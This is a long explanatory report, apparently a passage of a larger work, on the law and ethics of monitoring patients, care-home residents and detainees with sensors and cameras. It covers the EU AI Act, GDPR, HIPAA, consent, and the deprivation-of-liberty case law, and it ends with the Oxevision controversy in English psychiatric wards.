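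Great Britain still applies regulations from 2002 based on older EU directives, which also put products that directly monitor vital processes in class IIa or higher. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but largely does not regulate low-risk "general wellness" products. In all three places, the same hardware can be a medical device or a consumer product, depending on what its maker says it is for.

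### The AI Act and the ban on reading emotions at work

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones and leaves most others almost unregulated. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, from deployers, such as a hospital that uses it. A fall detector built on a trained model counts as AI, but a mat that sounds an alarm at a weight of 10 kg does not, because it infers nothing.

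The AI Act's own definition of biometric data does not require that the data could identify anyone. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that this omission is deliberate and include walking patterns and heartbeats among the characteristics covered. The same gait recording can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

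Article 5(1)(f) bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, unless the system is meant for medical or safety reasons. A hospital is not allowed to give its nurses wristbands that infer their mood. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans, the exception is narrow, and general monitoring of staff stress does not qualify. The Commission's list of emotions includes anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise and disgust, according to the law firm Freshfields. The Act's recitals exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, as well as merely detecting a movement or gesture.

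The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions protects staff and students. Patients, residents and prisoners are usually neither, so the Act does not stop a psychiatric ward from using software that infers fear or anger from a patient's movements, though it classes such software as high-risk. The imbalance of power that led legislators to protect employees is surely greater on a locked ward. The European Commission also notes that these systems have limited reliability and generalise poorly.

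The Act's definition of emotion recognition also covers intentions. A sensor that predicts a patient is about to leave the bed arguably infers an intention, but it probably falls outside the definition because it detects a movement that has already begun. Software that predicted self-harm from restlessness or pulse would be much harder to exclude.

### Two routes to high-risk status

Product law is one way an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two conditions that must both hold. The AI must be a regulated product, such as a medical device or radio equipment, or a safety component of one, and EU law must require an independent assessment of that product. These conditions make a class IIa breathing monitor with AI inside it high-risk, but not a class I device that the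 manufacturer certifies itself.

Radar and Wi-Fi sensors are radio equipment whether or not they are medical devices. Under the Commission's draft, detecting situations that may lead to physical harm is a safety function, and a fall detector does this. But these sensors usually don't meet the condition on independent assessment, because radio law lets manufacturers assess the safety of their own equipment. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a product no longer meets the condition if it needs independent assessment only for risks unrelated to health and safety, such as interference. On that wording, an assessment required only for privacy or data security would not count either.

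A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by a sensitive characteristic inferred from their body or behaviour. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that captures patients' gait, infers early symptoms of disease and assigns each patient to a stage. A product that uses residents' gait to grade their risk of falling as low or high looks much the same. Providers can sometimes avoid the high-risk label by showing that a listed system poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people, which includes evaluating their health or behaviour from personal data.

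Annex III also covers law enforcement and migration. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that "law enforcement" includes the execution of criminal penalties, so prisons are covered. The listed uses concern matters such as evidence, reoffending and profiling during investigations. None involves monitoring a prisoner's safety, so a fall or breathing monitor in a cell would need to qualify as high-risk by another route. The migration entry is broader and includes systems used to detect, recognise or identify people in the context of migration, asylum or border control. That wording seems aimed at borders, but a presence sensor in an immigration detention centre might fit it.

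High-risk status would help with some of the failures that researchers have found in activity recognition. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the product's life, keep logs, enable human oversight, and train and test on data that are sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. A fall detector trained only on simulated falls by healthy volunteers would be unlikely to meet that last requirement. The Digital Omnibus extended an exception that lets developers and institutions process special category data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. A hospital could use this exception to check whether a detector misses more falls among disabled patients, though deployers have no duty to check.

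### The dates now in force

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them in July 2026, by 16 months for systems listed in Annex III and by a year for regulated products.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans, including the one on emotion recognition at work and in education |
| 2 August 2025 | Penalties for breaking the bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to tell people that emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is in use |
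| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as biometrics, law enforcement and migration |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

The postponement followed a delay in the technical standards that providers need to show compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

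Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private care home that installs a breathing monitor in 2027 could therefore use it for years without these rules ever applying, while a public hospital with the same model could not. A year after the Act's bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any enforcement of them.

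The GDPR still applies alongside the AI Act. Public bodies that deploy Annex III systems will have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, and the Digital Omnibus lets them refer to their data protection impact assessment where the two assessments overlap. The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, but British manufacturers must follow it for products they sell in the EU.

### HIPAA and the American states

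The main federal health privacy law in the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), applies to health insurers, clearinghouses that process claims, and care providers that send certain transactions, such as insurance claims, electronically. It also applies to their contractors, known as business associates. HIPAA protects the identifiable health information they hold, so it covers a hospital's radar log. The hospital may use the log for treatment, payment and its own operations without the patient's authorisation.

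Under the GDPR, a European hospital needs a justification for each purpose, whereas under HIPAA an American one can go ahead if the purpose falls within those broad categories. The American hospital must analyse security risks and, except for treatment, use only the minimum necessary information, but it needs no general assessment of whether the monitoring is proportionate. Patients can complain to the federal health department but cannot sue under HIPAA.

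HIPAA's bigger gap is in who it covers. A wristband that a family buys for a grandparent usually falls outside the law because the company that runs the app is neither a provider nor a provider's contractor. An assisted-living home that takes only private payment and never bills an insurer electronically usually falls outside it too. So do some prison health services, because they don't bill insurers electronically either. Where HIPAA does apply in a prison, it lets the clinic share health information with the institution for purposes including safety and security, and inmates have no right to the usual privacy notice.

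State laws fill some of the gaps. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires written permission and lets people sue for $1,000 or more. But it covers only fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face, so it does not cover gait recordings. It also excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that a related exclusion could cover nurses' fingerprints that hospitals collected to control access to medicine cabinets.

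Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) fits passive sensing much better. It covers vital signs, bodily functions and health inferences drawn from other data, and its definition of biometric data includes gait patterns that contain identifying information. A company needs consent to collect such data unless it needs them to provide something the person asked for, and people can sue over violations. The Act exempts information that HIPAA protects. It also does not apply to government agencies, so it does not protect people in state prisons. Nevada has a similar law but does not allow private lawsuits.

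### Worked example: a radar fall detector in a single bedroom

Suppose a private care home in an EU country mounts a radar unit on the ceiling of room 12. The unit labels the occupant's activity every second, sends an alert to the night staff's phones when it detects a fall, and uploads its recordings to the manufacturer for 30 days.

The data are personal because staff know who lives in room 12. They are also health data, since a fall alert reveals something about a frail person's condition, and the nightly pattern of bed exits may reveal more. Under the GDPR, they are specially protected biometric data only if someone uses them to recognise the resident. The home is the controller and the manufacturer is its processor, so the manufacturer may handle the data only on the home's instructions.

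The home can rely on its contract with the resident or its legitimate interests under Article 6, together with the provision of care under Article 9(2)(h) if national law supports this and staff are bound by secrecy. It must tell the resident, or whoever represents them, what the unit records and why. If it relies on legitimate interests, the resident may object.

Data minimisation rules out most of what the unit does by default. The unit produces about 2.6 million labels in 30 days, but the alarm needs only the latest few. The home should turn off the upload, keep the alerts for as long as they are needed for the care record and delete the rest at once. Using the recordings to improve the manufacturer's model is a separate purpose, which the home cannot justify as part of this resident's care.

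The impact assessment then has to test whether the radar is necessary. It should compare the radar with simpler equipment, such as a bedside mat, and use evidence from people like the resident. Lahr and colleagues reported a high rate of false alarms for radar, which weakens the case for it unless staff have time to answer the alarms. The assessment must also cover visitors and care workers, because the radar records everyone in the room.

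If the manufacturer sells the unit purely as an alarm, it can argue that the unit is not a medical device. If so, the unit is radio equipment whose safety the manufacturer may assess itself, and it is not high-risk under the AI Act. A software update can change this, even if the radar stays the same. If the unit also measures breathing for clinical use, it becomes a class IIa or IIb medical device, and the high-risk rules apply from August 2028. If it sorts residents into stages of Parkinson's disease by their walk, or flags distress, it falls within Annex III of the AI Act, and the rules apply from December 2027.

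A care home can also make an ordinary system high-risk by changing its purpose. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer that does this takes on the provider's duties, including documentation and testing. A manager who started using the alarm's movement data to pick out residents with early dementia could therefore make the home legally responsible for those duties.

In Washington State, the answer would depend first on how the home gets paid. HIPAA covers a nursing home that electronically bills Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. That home could use the alerts for treatment without asking the resident if the manufacturer signed a business associate contract. An assisted-living home that takes only private payment would probably come under My Health My Data instead. It would need the resident's consent unless the resident had asked for a service that requires the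 sensor, and a resident monitored without consent or such a request could sue.

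## Can a patient, a resident or a detained person consent to being sensed?

A care home could have a legal basis other than consent for processing a resident's radar data and still need the resident's agreement to use the radar at all. That agreement is consent to care, like the consent needed before taking blood, and is separate from consent under data protection law.

The *Vision based patient monitoring system (VBPMS) policy* of RDaSH, a mental health trust covering Rotherham, Doncaster and South Humber in England, bars staff from switching on a bedroom camera until the patient explicitly agrees. To process the data, the trust relies on its public task and the provision of care rather than on consent. If a patient withdraws consent, staff must stop monitoring unless they have another legal authority for it, but the data already collected stay in the health record, and the trust may use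 them for purposes such as incident reviews and audits. Many patients would expect withdrawal to erase the recordings too, so staff need to explain beforehand that it does not.

### What makes consent to a sensor valid

Consent to care is valid if the person has enough information, has the capacity to decide, decides freely and can later change their mind. In England, capacity means the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. The person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. An unwise choice does not prove that someone lacks capacity.

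Because capacity depends on the decision, a person with dementia may be able to consent to one sensor and not to another. Many residents would understand "this mat tells the nurse when you get up", but far fewer would follow an explanation of a radar unit that sends a month of movement recordings to its manufacturer. A home that chooses the simpler device may be able to ask the resident directly. Forgetting the conversation the next day does not legally invalidate the decision. But a resident who has forgotten the sensor can no longer object to it, so staff have to keep explaining it.

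In acute psychosis, the difficulty is more often in weighing the information. One patient may refuse a camera because they believe it broadcasts their thoughts, and another because they don't want strangers to see them asleep. Only the first refusal suggests a loss of capacity, but the two can be hard to tell apart on a busy admission ward, and one patient may have both reasons. A patient who suspects they are being watched is also partly right, since the camera lets staff see them from outside the room.

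Detained people can still have the capacity to consent, but it is doubtful whether they can choose freely. The staff who ask a patient to accept a camera also influence decisions about leave and discharge, so the patient may agree in order to seem cooperative. The Mental Health Act 1983 lets clinicians give detained patients much of their treatment for mental disorder without consent, but it is debatable whether estimating someone's pulse with a camera counts as treatment. Prisoners and immigration detainees have even less reason to believe that they can refuse without consequences.

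How easily a patient can withdraw consent depends on the equipment. A patient can take off a wristband, but has to ask staff to switch off a camera in the wall and then trust that they did. Withdrawing from Wi-Fi sensing is harder still, because one access point may cover several rooms, and the hospital then cannot switch off sensing for one patient without affecting the neighbours. The patient also cannot consent for visitors or staff who enter the room.

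### From blanket use to opting in

Institutions can handle these problems in several ways, which differ most in what happens when somebody objects.

| Arrangement | On admission | If the person objects |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket use | The sensor runs in every room | Nothing changes |
| Opt-out, or "implicit consent" | The sensor runs, and staff tell the patient about it | A clinician decides whether to switch it off |
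| Opt-in, or "explicit consent" | The sensor stays off until the patient agrees | It stays off, or staff switch it off |
| Best-interests decision | Staff find that the person lacks capacity and decide with those close to them | The objection is evidence of the person's wishes but does not settle the matter |
| Advance statement | Staff look for wishes that the person recorded while well | Staff have to weigh the earlier wish against the present one |

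The terms "implicit" and "explicit" consent come from Odunlade, Pithouse and Hasler (2022), *Vision-based patient monitoring systems (VBPMS) in mental health wards*, national guidance that England's mental health nurse directors approved. The guidance recommended neither model, but reported that most providers with bedroom cameras used some form of implicit consent. Under implicit consent, a patient who arrives in crisis and says nothing about a camera has not agreed to it, and a patient who objects may have to accept the clinician's decision.

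Odunlade and colleagues also explain why hospitals might prefer not to let patients switch the camera off. Some patients have suicidal thoughts or compulsions that they cannot predict or don't want to reveal, so a ward cannot know in advance whom the camera will help. Staff may forget which rooms have the camera off, and a new patient may move into an unmonitored room that everyone assumes is monitored. The working group behind the guidance included the UK managing director of Oxehealth, the only supplier it knew of, though it excluded supplier representatives from some discussions. The guidance attributes its views on consent largely to the group's service users and carers.

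Checking the system at each admission can address the risk of forgotten rooms. Staff at RDaSH do this if the patient has agreed to the system or staff have made a best-interests decision. An opt-in approach takes more work because staff must be able to explain the system, assess capacity and manage different choices on one ward. Odunlade and colleagues advise against fitting cameras in only some of a ward's bedrooms, but a hospital can fit them in every bedroom and activate each one individually.

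A best-interests decision applies only when the person lacks capacity to decide about the sensor. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, staff must consider the person's past and present wishes and whether a less restrictive option would work. At RDaSH, the decision may authorise only the least restrictive use that meets the person's needs. If an older patient's only risk is falling at night, staff could justify an alert when the patient leaves the bed but would struggle to justify routine video checks.

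Advance statements suit people whose illness comes and goes. Someone with bipolar disorder who has spent time on a monitored ward can say, while well, whether the camera reassured or frightened them. In England, staff must take the statement into account but do not have to follow it. An advance decision to refuse treatment can be binding, but it is uncertain whether a sensor counts as treatment, and the Mental Health Act can override some refusals by detained patients. RDaSH already records a similar but narrower preference by asking patients who agree to the camera whether they want staff to tell them afterwards if their privacy was compromised.

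Such statements work less well in dementia, where monitoring may begin years after the statement was made. Someone who once wrote that they would accept "a fall alarm" was probably not thinking of a radar unit that also measures breathing. Their feelings may also have changed, and the law requires staff to consider their current feelings.

### What English guidance asks of hospitals

In February 2025, NHS England took a firmer line than the nurse directors. In *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care*, it told hospitals always to seek consent from patients who have capacity, and never to apply a technology to a whole ward as a "blanket approach". By that standard, keeping the camera running until someone complains is unacceptable, though NHS England does not rule out implicit consent by name.

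For a patient who lacks capacity, staff should first ask anyone with legal power to consent, such as someone with parental responsibility or an attorney the patient appointed. If there is no such person, staff should make a best-interests decision with the family, carers or an advocate. If the patient regains capacity, staff must ask the patient for consent before continuing. The care plan should name the technology, give the reason for it and explain how to withdraw consent, and the patient should get a copy.

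The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and care homes in England, looks for consent or a best-interests assessment only for patients who are not detained. For detained patients, inspectors using CQC's *Brief guide*, updated in August 2025, check that providers have followed the principles of the Mental Health Act Code of Practice and considered the patients' views. NHS England makes no such exception in its passage on consent, so a hospital that monitors a detained patient who has capacity and refuses could satisfy the inspectors while departing from NHS England's principles. CQC does rule out covert use, and it expects clear signs showing where the cameras are.

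RDaSH follows the stricter approach. If a patient with capacity refuses the camera, staff must not use it, and the team has to consider other ways of keeping the patient safe. Senior clinicians review each decision within 24 hours, and it is reviewed again at least weekly. The trust is less clear about seclusion, where staff confine a patient alone in a room. Staff must turn the system on when seclusion begins and may not pause it. The instruction makes no exception for patients who refuse, but it refers back to the rest of the policy, so the consent rule might still apply. The trust gives patients in seclusion the least choice about the camera, even though it adds the least protection there because they are already under constant observation.

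The National Survivor User Network, a charity led by people who have experienced mental ill-health, objected that NHS England's principles are not binding, calling them "a weak appeal" to trusts, which face no consequences for ignoring them. It also argued that patients are left to make sure their care is legal, because a trust that breaks the law may face no challenge unless a patient brings one. It wanted NHS England to halt for-profit surveillance technologies at once and to write enforceable safeguards with patients.

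NSUN is right that the principles are only guidance, but some of the law behind them binds hospitals, including data protection law, the Human Rights Act and a care regulation on consent that CQC can enforce. The principles have also had some influence, as RDaSH cites them as the reason for its consent rule. But one trust's policy is weak evidence about the others, and a patient in crisis would struggle to find out which rules their own trust has adopted.

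### When monitoring counts towards a deprivation of liberty

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects physical liberty. If someone's care amounts to a deprivation of liberty, the state must authorise it through a legal procedure, and the person must be able to challenge it in court. In England and Wales, local authorities authorise such care in hospitals and care homes under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards. In other settings, the Court of Protection, which makes decisions about people who lack capacity, authorises it. A sensor can contribute to a deprivation of liberty if it alerts staff whenever someone heads for the door and staff then bring the person back.

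From 2014, the test for deprivation of liberty came from the UK Supreme Court case *Cheshire West*, about three people with learning disabilities. The majority held that people who lacked capacity to agree to their living arrangements were deprived of their liberty if they were under "continuous supervision and control" and not free to leave. It made no difference whether they were content, how homely the place was or why staff restricted them. Bed sensors and door alarms could easily help to meet the supervision requirement. After 2014, annual referrals under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards grew from about 13,700 to 332,455, according to Solicitors Journal's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West in landmark deprivation of liberty ruling*.

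On 2 June 2026, seven justices unanimously overruled that decision. According to the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), courts must look at the person's whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how staff apply them. Supervision and control remain relevant, but no single factor is decisive. Courts may also consider how normal the setting is, what the restrictions are for and whether the person objects. In borderline cases, they should ask how close the situation comes to confinement in a prison cell.

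The ruling also gave "valid consent" a separate meaning under Article 5. Someone who lacks capacity in domestic law can still consent to confinement if they have a basic awareness of their living arrangements and can communicate whether they are happy with them. If there is serious doubt about their view, nobody may infer consent.

That low threshold applies to confinement, and a resident's contentment does not count as consent to a sensor. A woman who is settled and cheerful in her care home may not know there is a radar unit on the ceiling. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland’s Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, point out that the court distinguished consent under Article 5 from a waiver of Convention rights, which must be free and fully informed and requires legal capacity. A home could therefore hardly argue that her contentment waived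 her right to privacy.

Courts still take monitoring into account after the ruling, but it rarely seems to be decisive. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, a post on a legal website, reproduces a passage in which the justices name electronic monitoring among the measures that carers could overuse or misuse even in someone's own home. Lower courts have since reached different results on different facts:

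- A woman in supported living was confined, the judge found in Court of Protection's *Oxfordshire County Council v P*, decided in July 2026. *Early post-AGNI court judgments*, an online discussion that quotes the ruling, lists locked outside doors and sensors on the front and bedroom doors among her restrictions.
- A 25-year-old autistic man with a learning disability was not confined, although he needed close supervision and would never be free to leave any home where he was safe. The judge in this case, which Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) describes, gave weight to the fact that his condition would always require such restrictions. The 2014 test would almost certainly have led to the opposite result.
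- A woman living in an annexe of her family's home was not deprived of her liberty, although a night carer in another room watched her on a tablet through a camera above her bed. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Considering ‘deprivation of liberty’ in a family home setting after AGNI* (2026) reports that the parents disconnected a second camera, in the bathroom, which the local authority thought was not in her best interests.

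In the annexe case, the outcome on liberty did not settle whether the cameras were acceptable, and the same is true in hospitals. The Supreme Court said that a patient in hospital for treatment would not ordinarily count as deprived of liberty, even if staff stopped them leaving while medication left them confused. Objections to a sensor on a general ward will therefore mostly concern privacy and best interests. Prisoners in cells and patients detained under the Mental Health Act are clearly deprived of liberty, with or without a sensor.

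The new test may be more lenient towards sensors than towards staff. Objection now carries great weight, and people object to what they notice. *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), government guidance issued after the ruling, lists trying to leave and pushing staff away as signs of objection. A resident who is followed by a carer all day can push the carer away, but may never react to a radar unit. A resident who has not noticed a sensor has not accepted it, though one could argue that unnoticed supervision is less of a restriction, since the Supreme Court said that a person's experience of a restriction matters.

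A recent hospital case shows why silence is weak evidence of consent. *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) describes a 17-year-old with a severe learning disability who needed an operation. The judge noted that she usually expressed her preferences by reacting to what was happening, so the court could safely say only that she had not yet objected. Passive sensing may never give such a person anything to react to.

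Medication can also hide a person's objections. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *What does normality look like for the person?* (2026) describes another case, in which the restrictions on a 26-year-old man who does not speak included a bed sensor and checks every 15 minutes at night. Lawyers acting for him argued that he seemed content. The judge was troubled that their analysis did not mention that an antipsychotic drug appeared to have helped reduce his self-injury.

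Sensors can also provide evidence of objection. For example, a door contact may record a resident trying the front door nine times a night. Government guidance lists attempts to leave as one sign of objection, so staff who saw this log and described the resident as settled would be ignoring that sign.

Three charities that intervened in the Supreme Court case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. The government expects the ruling to reduce the number of authorisations significantly, which would mean fewer people have an independent assessor examine their care, including any sensors. The justices said that the wish for regular reviews was not a good reason to stretch the definition of deprivation of liberty, and that people in care have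 other protections. The Mental Capacity Act still requires a best-interests decision before staff monitor someone who cannot consent, but the staff who want the sensor will often make that decision.

### Can consent justify monitoring that has no clinical purpose?

Consent alone does not justify using a sensor that does not help the patient, just as it does not justify a pointless operation. If a camera does not make patients safer, asking them to accept it means asking them to give up privacy for nothing. In a locked ward, the request itself puts pressure on them. Data protection law supports this argument, because its exception for care covers only necessary processing, even if the patient agrees to more.

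NHS England's principles similarly treat consent as one requirement among several. A technology must also be proportionate and have evidence behind it. The principles quote a review that NHS England requested, which found that current evidence "does not support the use of surveillance technologies" to improve safety or care quality or to reduce costs in mental health wards. NSUN asked why, then, NHS England had not stopped their use. NHS England instead advises trusts that want to proceed on minimal evidence to be cautious and run an independently evaluated trial first.

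The counterargument is that refusing monitoring may lead to a death. Odunlade and colleagues cite 1,109 suicides among mental health inpatients in the UK between 2009 and 2019. They say staff using a camera system averted a catastrophe in numerous cases, but give no details. They add that, under existing practice, a patient who refuses the camera may have staff opening the door every hour or sitting outside with it open all night, which many people would find more intrusive. Hospitals also have a duty to protect life. In *Rabone* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a hospital had breached this duty by letting a voluntary patient at real and immediate risk of suicide go home.

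This reply justifies watching a high-risk patient, but not necessarily with a sensor. A patient who refuses a camera has not refused all observation, and RDaSH's rules for its system weaken the claim that refusal leaves someone unprotected. The system does not alert staff if a patient's breathing or pulse stops. Staff must check in person if they know of or suspect a risk of self-harm, or if bedding hides the patient's face or body. The patients most likely to die therefore need a member of staff at the bedside whether or not they accept the camera.

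The case for overriding a patient's refusal would be stronger if the sensor reliably detected emergencies that staff missed between checks and if the alternative was more intrusive. Staff would still need legal authority to override a patient who has capacity, and they would have to show that the particular patient is at risk, so a rule for the whole ward would not be enough. For a patient at low risk, the argument that sensing could save their life is much weaker, and staff should normally accept a refusal.

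## What happened when English psychiatric wards installed bedroom monitoring?

English psychiatric wards began using Oxevision, a camera-based system for monitoring patients in their bedrooms, about a decade ago. This was long before NHS England told hospitals to always ask for consent from patients able to give it. The system's maker, Oxehealth, renamed itself LIO in August 2025. Most of the public evidence about Oxevision comes from Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust (EPUT), an early adopter. A public inquiry into deaths among Essex mental health patients has questioned the trust, the company and former patients who want the cameras removed.

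### What the camera records and who can see it

The unit is a white box near the ceiling in a corner of the bedroom. Its camera is sensitive to infrared light, so it also works at night. Like an optical wristband, a camera can estimate pulse from small changes in the light that the skin reflects. Software averages the brightness of a patch of skin in each frame and looks for a steady rhythm. If the brightness peaks 1.2 times a second, the pulse is 72 beats a minute. Breathing is easier to measure because the chest rises and falls. Both measurements work only while the patient is fairly still and visible to the camera.

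The system also alerts staff to patient activity that each hospital can choose, such as entering the bathroom or standing in the camera's blind spot, according to Bindmans, the law firm that represents the campaign group Stop Oxevision. A bathroom alert does not require a camera in the bathroom, since the software only has to register that the patient went in and has not come out.

Staff can open a live video feed of the bedroom. Novara Media's *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* reports that the video is unblurred and that some children's wards also have the cameras. According to Pharmacy Business, alerts come with 15 seconds of clear footage. Such a time limit gives little protection if staff can keep refreshing the view, an issue that Zephan Trent, EPUT's director of strategy, transformation and digital, addressed at the inquiry. The BBC's *Trust admits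 'possible' misuse of monitoring system* reports that Trent accepted that staff could misuse the system.

Limits on viewing also do not restrict recording. Data protection law treats recording as processing even if nobody watches the video, so a trust has to justify filming a patient all night as well as each viewing by a nurse.

Patients have found it hard to learn what happens to the video. Woodward reports in *NHS trust criticised for remote patient monitoring* that staff gave a former EPUT patient, known as Miss B, contradictory information about whether the system was recording her and how long the trust kept any footage. The law requires a data controller to tell people how long it will store their data, or how it decides this. A patient who cannot get a clear answer about storage does not have enough information to consent.

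Oxehealth's *Data Protection Impact Assessment* for its work at EPUT covers the company's software and services, and describes the compliance checklist the company goes through before it starts a project with any hospital. But the hospital is the controller, and most of the privacy risk comes from how its own staff use the feed. Someone who made a freedom of information request to EPUT complained that they had asked for assessments of how trust staff used Oxevision, and that the document the trust linked to explicitly did not cover this. The complaint does not prove that the trust had no such assessment, but a patient looking for one would have had trouble finding it.

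### How many trusts use it

Published figures for the share of England's mental health trusts with bedroom monitoring range from 40% to half. Bindmans took its figure of 50% from the maker's website. The BBC reported half in October 2025, and *Do remote monitoring systems compromise patients' rights?*, an April 2026 article for doctors, put it at roughly half. Novara Media and the Guardian both gave 40% in June 2026.

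The counts may differ because they measure different things. Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*, a news agency report from October 2026, says that half of the trusts have used Oxevision, a figure that would include any that have stopped. Some trusts may also have dropped it between the earlier and later counts. England has around 50 mental health trusts, so the counts differ by about five.

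Neither percentage shows how many wards or patients are involved, because a trust with cameras on one ward counts the same as a trust with cameras on all of them. The figure on the maker's website, 70 million hours of patient treatment, gives a better idea of the scale. If each hour is one patient in one room, that is about 8,000 years of monitoring.

### The case for the cameras and the campaign against them

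The maker and the trust present Oxevision as an addition to in-person checks. The software can alert staff to go to the room as soon as it detects a problem between checks, and a nurse can take a sleeping patient's pulse without opening the door.

Laura Cozens, the company's head of patient safety, defended the system at the Lampard Inquiry on 13 October 2025 (*Hearing Day 27*, 2025). Hits Radio reports her evidence that it had played a critical role in preventing serious incidents, including falls on a dementia ward, and had supported staff in 1,774 incidents where patients could otherwise have come to serious harm. She said it also spared staff paperwork, but accepted that it "may not be suitable for everyone". When the inquiry's lawyer asked whether filming a patient 24 hours a day was a very significant invasion of privacy, she answered "Possibly, yes". The company can still defend the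 product, because the law allows serious intrusions that are necessary and proportionate. But after that answer it needs strong evidence of benefit, and cannot argue that the intrusion is too slight to matter.

Stop Oxevision, a group led by people who have experienced psychiatric wards, has campaigned since at least June 2023. The Canary reported that it first asked NHS England to halt use of the system until an independent review examined its risks and legality. The group objects to filming in the one fairly private space a patient has, and to the effect on people whose illness or past abuse already makes them afraid of being watched. It also says nothing can stop staff from opening the feed to watch a patient in a private moment.

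Campaigners also dispute that the cameras only add to human care. In the BBC's *'Filming me sleep on ward made my mental health worse'*, a former patient called Nell calls the experience "dehumanising" and "isolating", and says that nobody came into her room to engage with her. A nurse who can take a pulse by camera from the corridor doesn't have to disturb a sleeping patient, but on a short-staffed ward the nurse also has one less reason to go in and talk to a patient who is awake and desperate. Both the company's account and Nell's can be true, because the effect depends on the ward.

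The CQC review *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* found a risk that staff would rely too heavily on the technology, and that a lack of policy and guidance made consent harder to handle. It cites the British Institute of Human Rights, which thinks cameras can help in the care of some patients and violate the rights of others. That view suggests asking each patient, rather than running the cameras on everyone or banning them outright.

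### Consent in Essex before 2026

For years, EPUT did not ask each patient for consent to the camera. The trust said in its reply to the freedom of information request that a patient's clinical team decided whether to switch off the camera in that patient's room. If the team agreed to switch it off, staff isolated the room from the system, and the monitor in the ward office showed "Camera off". Staff also had to record the decision, revise the care plan, file an incident report and discuss the system with the patient again at agreed intervals.

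The arrangement made it easier to leave the camera on, because that took no decision or paperwork. National guidance had raised the concern that staff might forget which rooms had no monitoring if patients could opt out. The "Camera off" label on the monitor addressed this by showing staff which rooms those were.

In January 2026, Novara Media's *NHS Trust Spent Millions on Controversial 'Spy Camera' Tech* reported that an NHS trust had admitted that staff assumed "implicit consent" and that the trust "should have done better". The article also draws on accounts from staff and former patients at NHS trusts. Staff told some patients that filming was trust policy, and a patient called Ellie, who protested, was told she had "no choice".

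People who contact a journalist are more likely than others to have had a bad experience, so their accounts cannot show how common such experiences were. An audit supports the accounts, though. Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026) reports that a 2025 review of how EPUT obtained consent for Oxevision gave only "limited assurance", the phrase auditors use when they find significant weaknesses in an organisation's controls.

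### The ombudsman's decision on Miss B

Miss B entered an EPUT ward in October 2021. At first, a member of staff stayed with her at all times. When the trust later let her be alone in her room, she became frightened of the system that was still observing her. She told the BBC that staff came in while she was showering, told her how many minutes she had been there and said "we're getting loads of alerts, can you hurry up in the bathroom". She said nobody had asked for her consent, the ward displayed no information about the cameras, and staff refused to turn hers off. She stayed for another five to six months and describes her anxiety in that time as the worst it had ever been.

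She complained, and the case reached the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints that the NHS has not resolved. The ombudsman partly upheld the complaint. Novara Media lists four failings:

- The trust did not seek her consent.
- It did not give her adequate information about the technology.
- It did not turn the camera off when she asked.
- It did not keep sufficient records.

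The ombudsman found that the use of Oxevision had "exacerbated [Miss B's] anxiety and undermined her trust", and told EPUT to pay her £925, which is between £5 and £6 for each day of her five- to six-month stay. Ann Sheridan, the trust's executive nurse, apologised to her.

Stop Oxevision dates the order to March 2026, and Novara Media dates it to April. Stop Oxevision announced it on 29 April and other coverage followed within a day, so Novara Media may have used the month the news came out. Either way, Miss B waited about four and a half years from her admission for the decision.

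The ombudsman's decision concerned one trust's treatment of one patient, a narrower scope than some of the coverage suggests. It did not find that bedroom cameras are wrong in themselves. Rebecca Hilsenrath, the ombudsman's chief executive, said that technology "can greatly improve health outcomes" if hospitals follow national guidelines. Campaigners could cite the decision as proof that patients had suffered, while the trust could treat it as a consent problem that a better policy would solve.

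### The switch to opt-in

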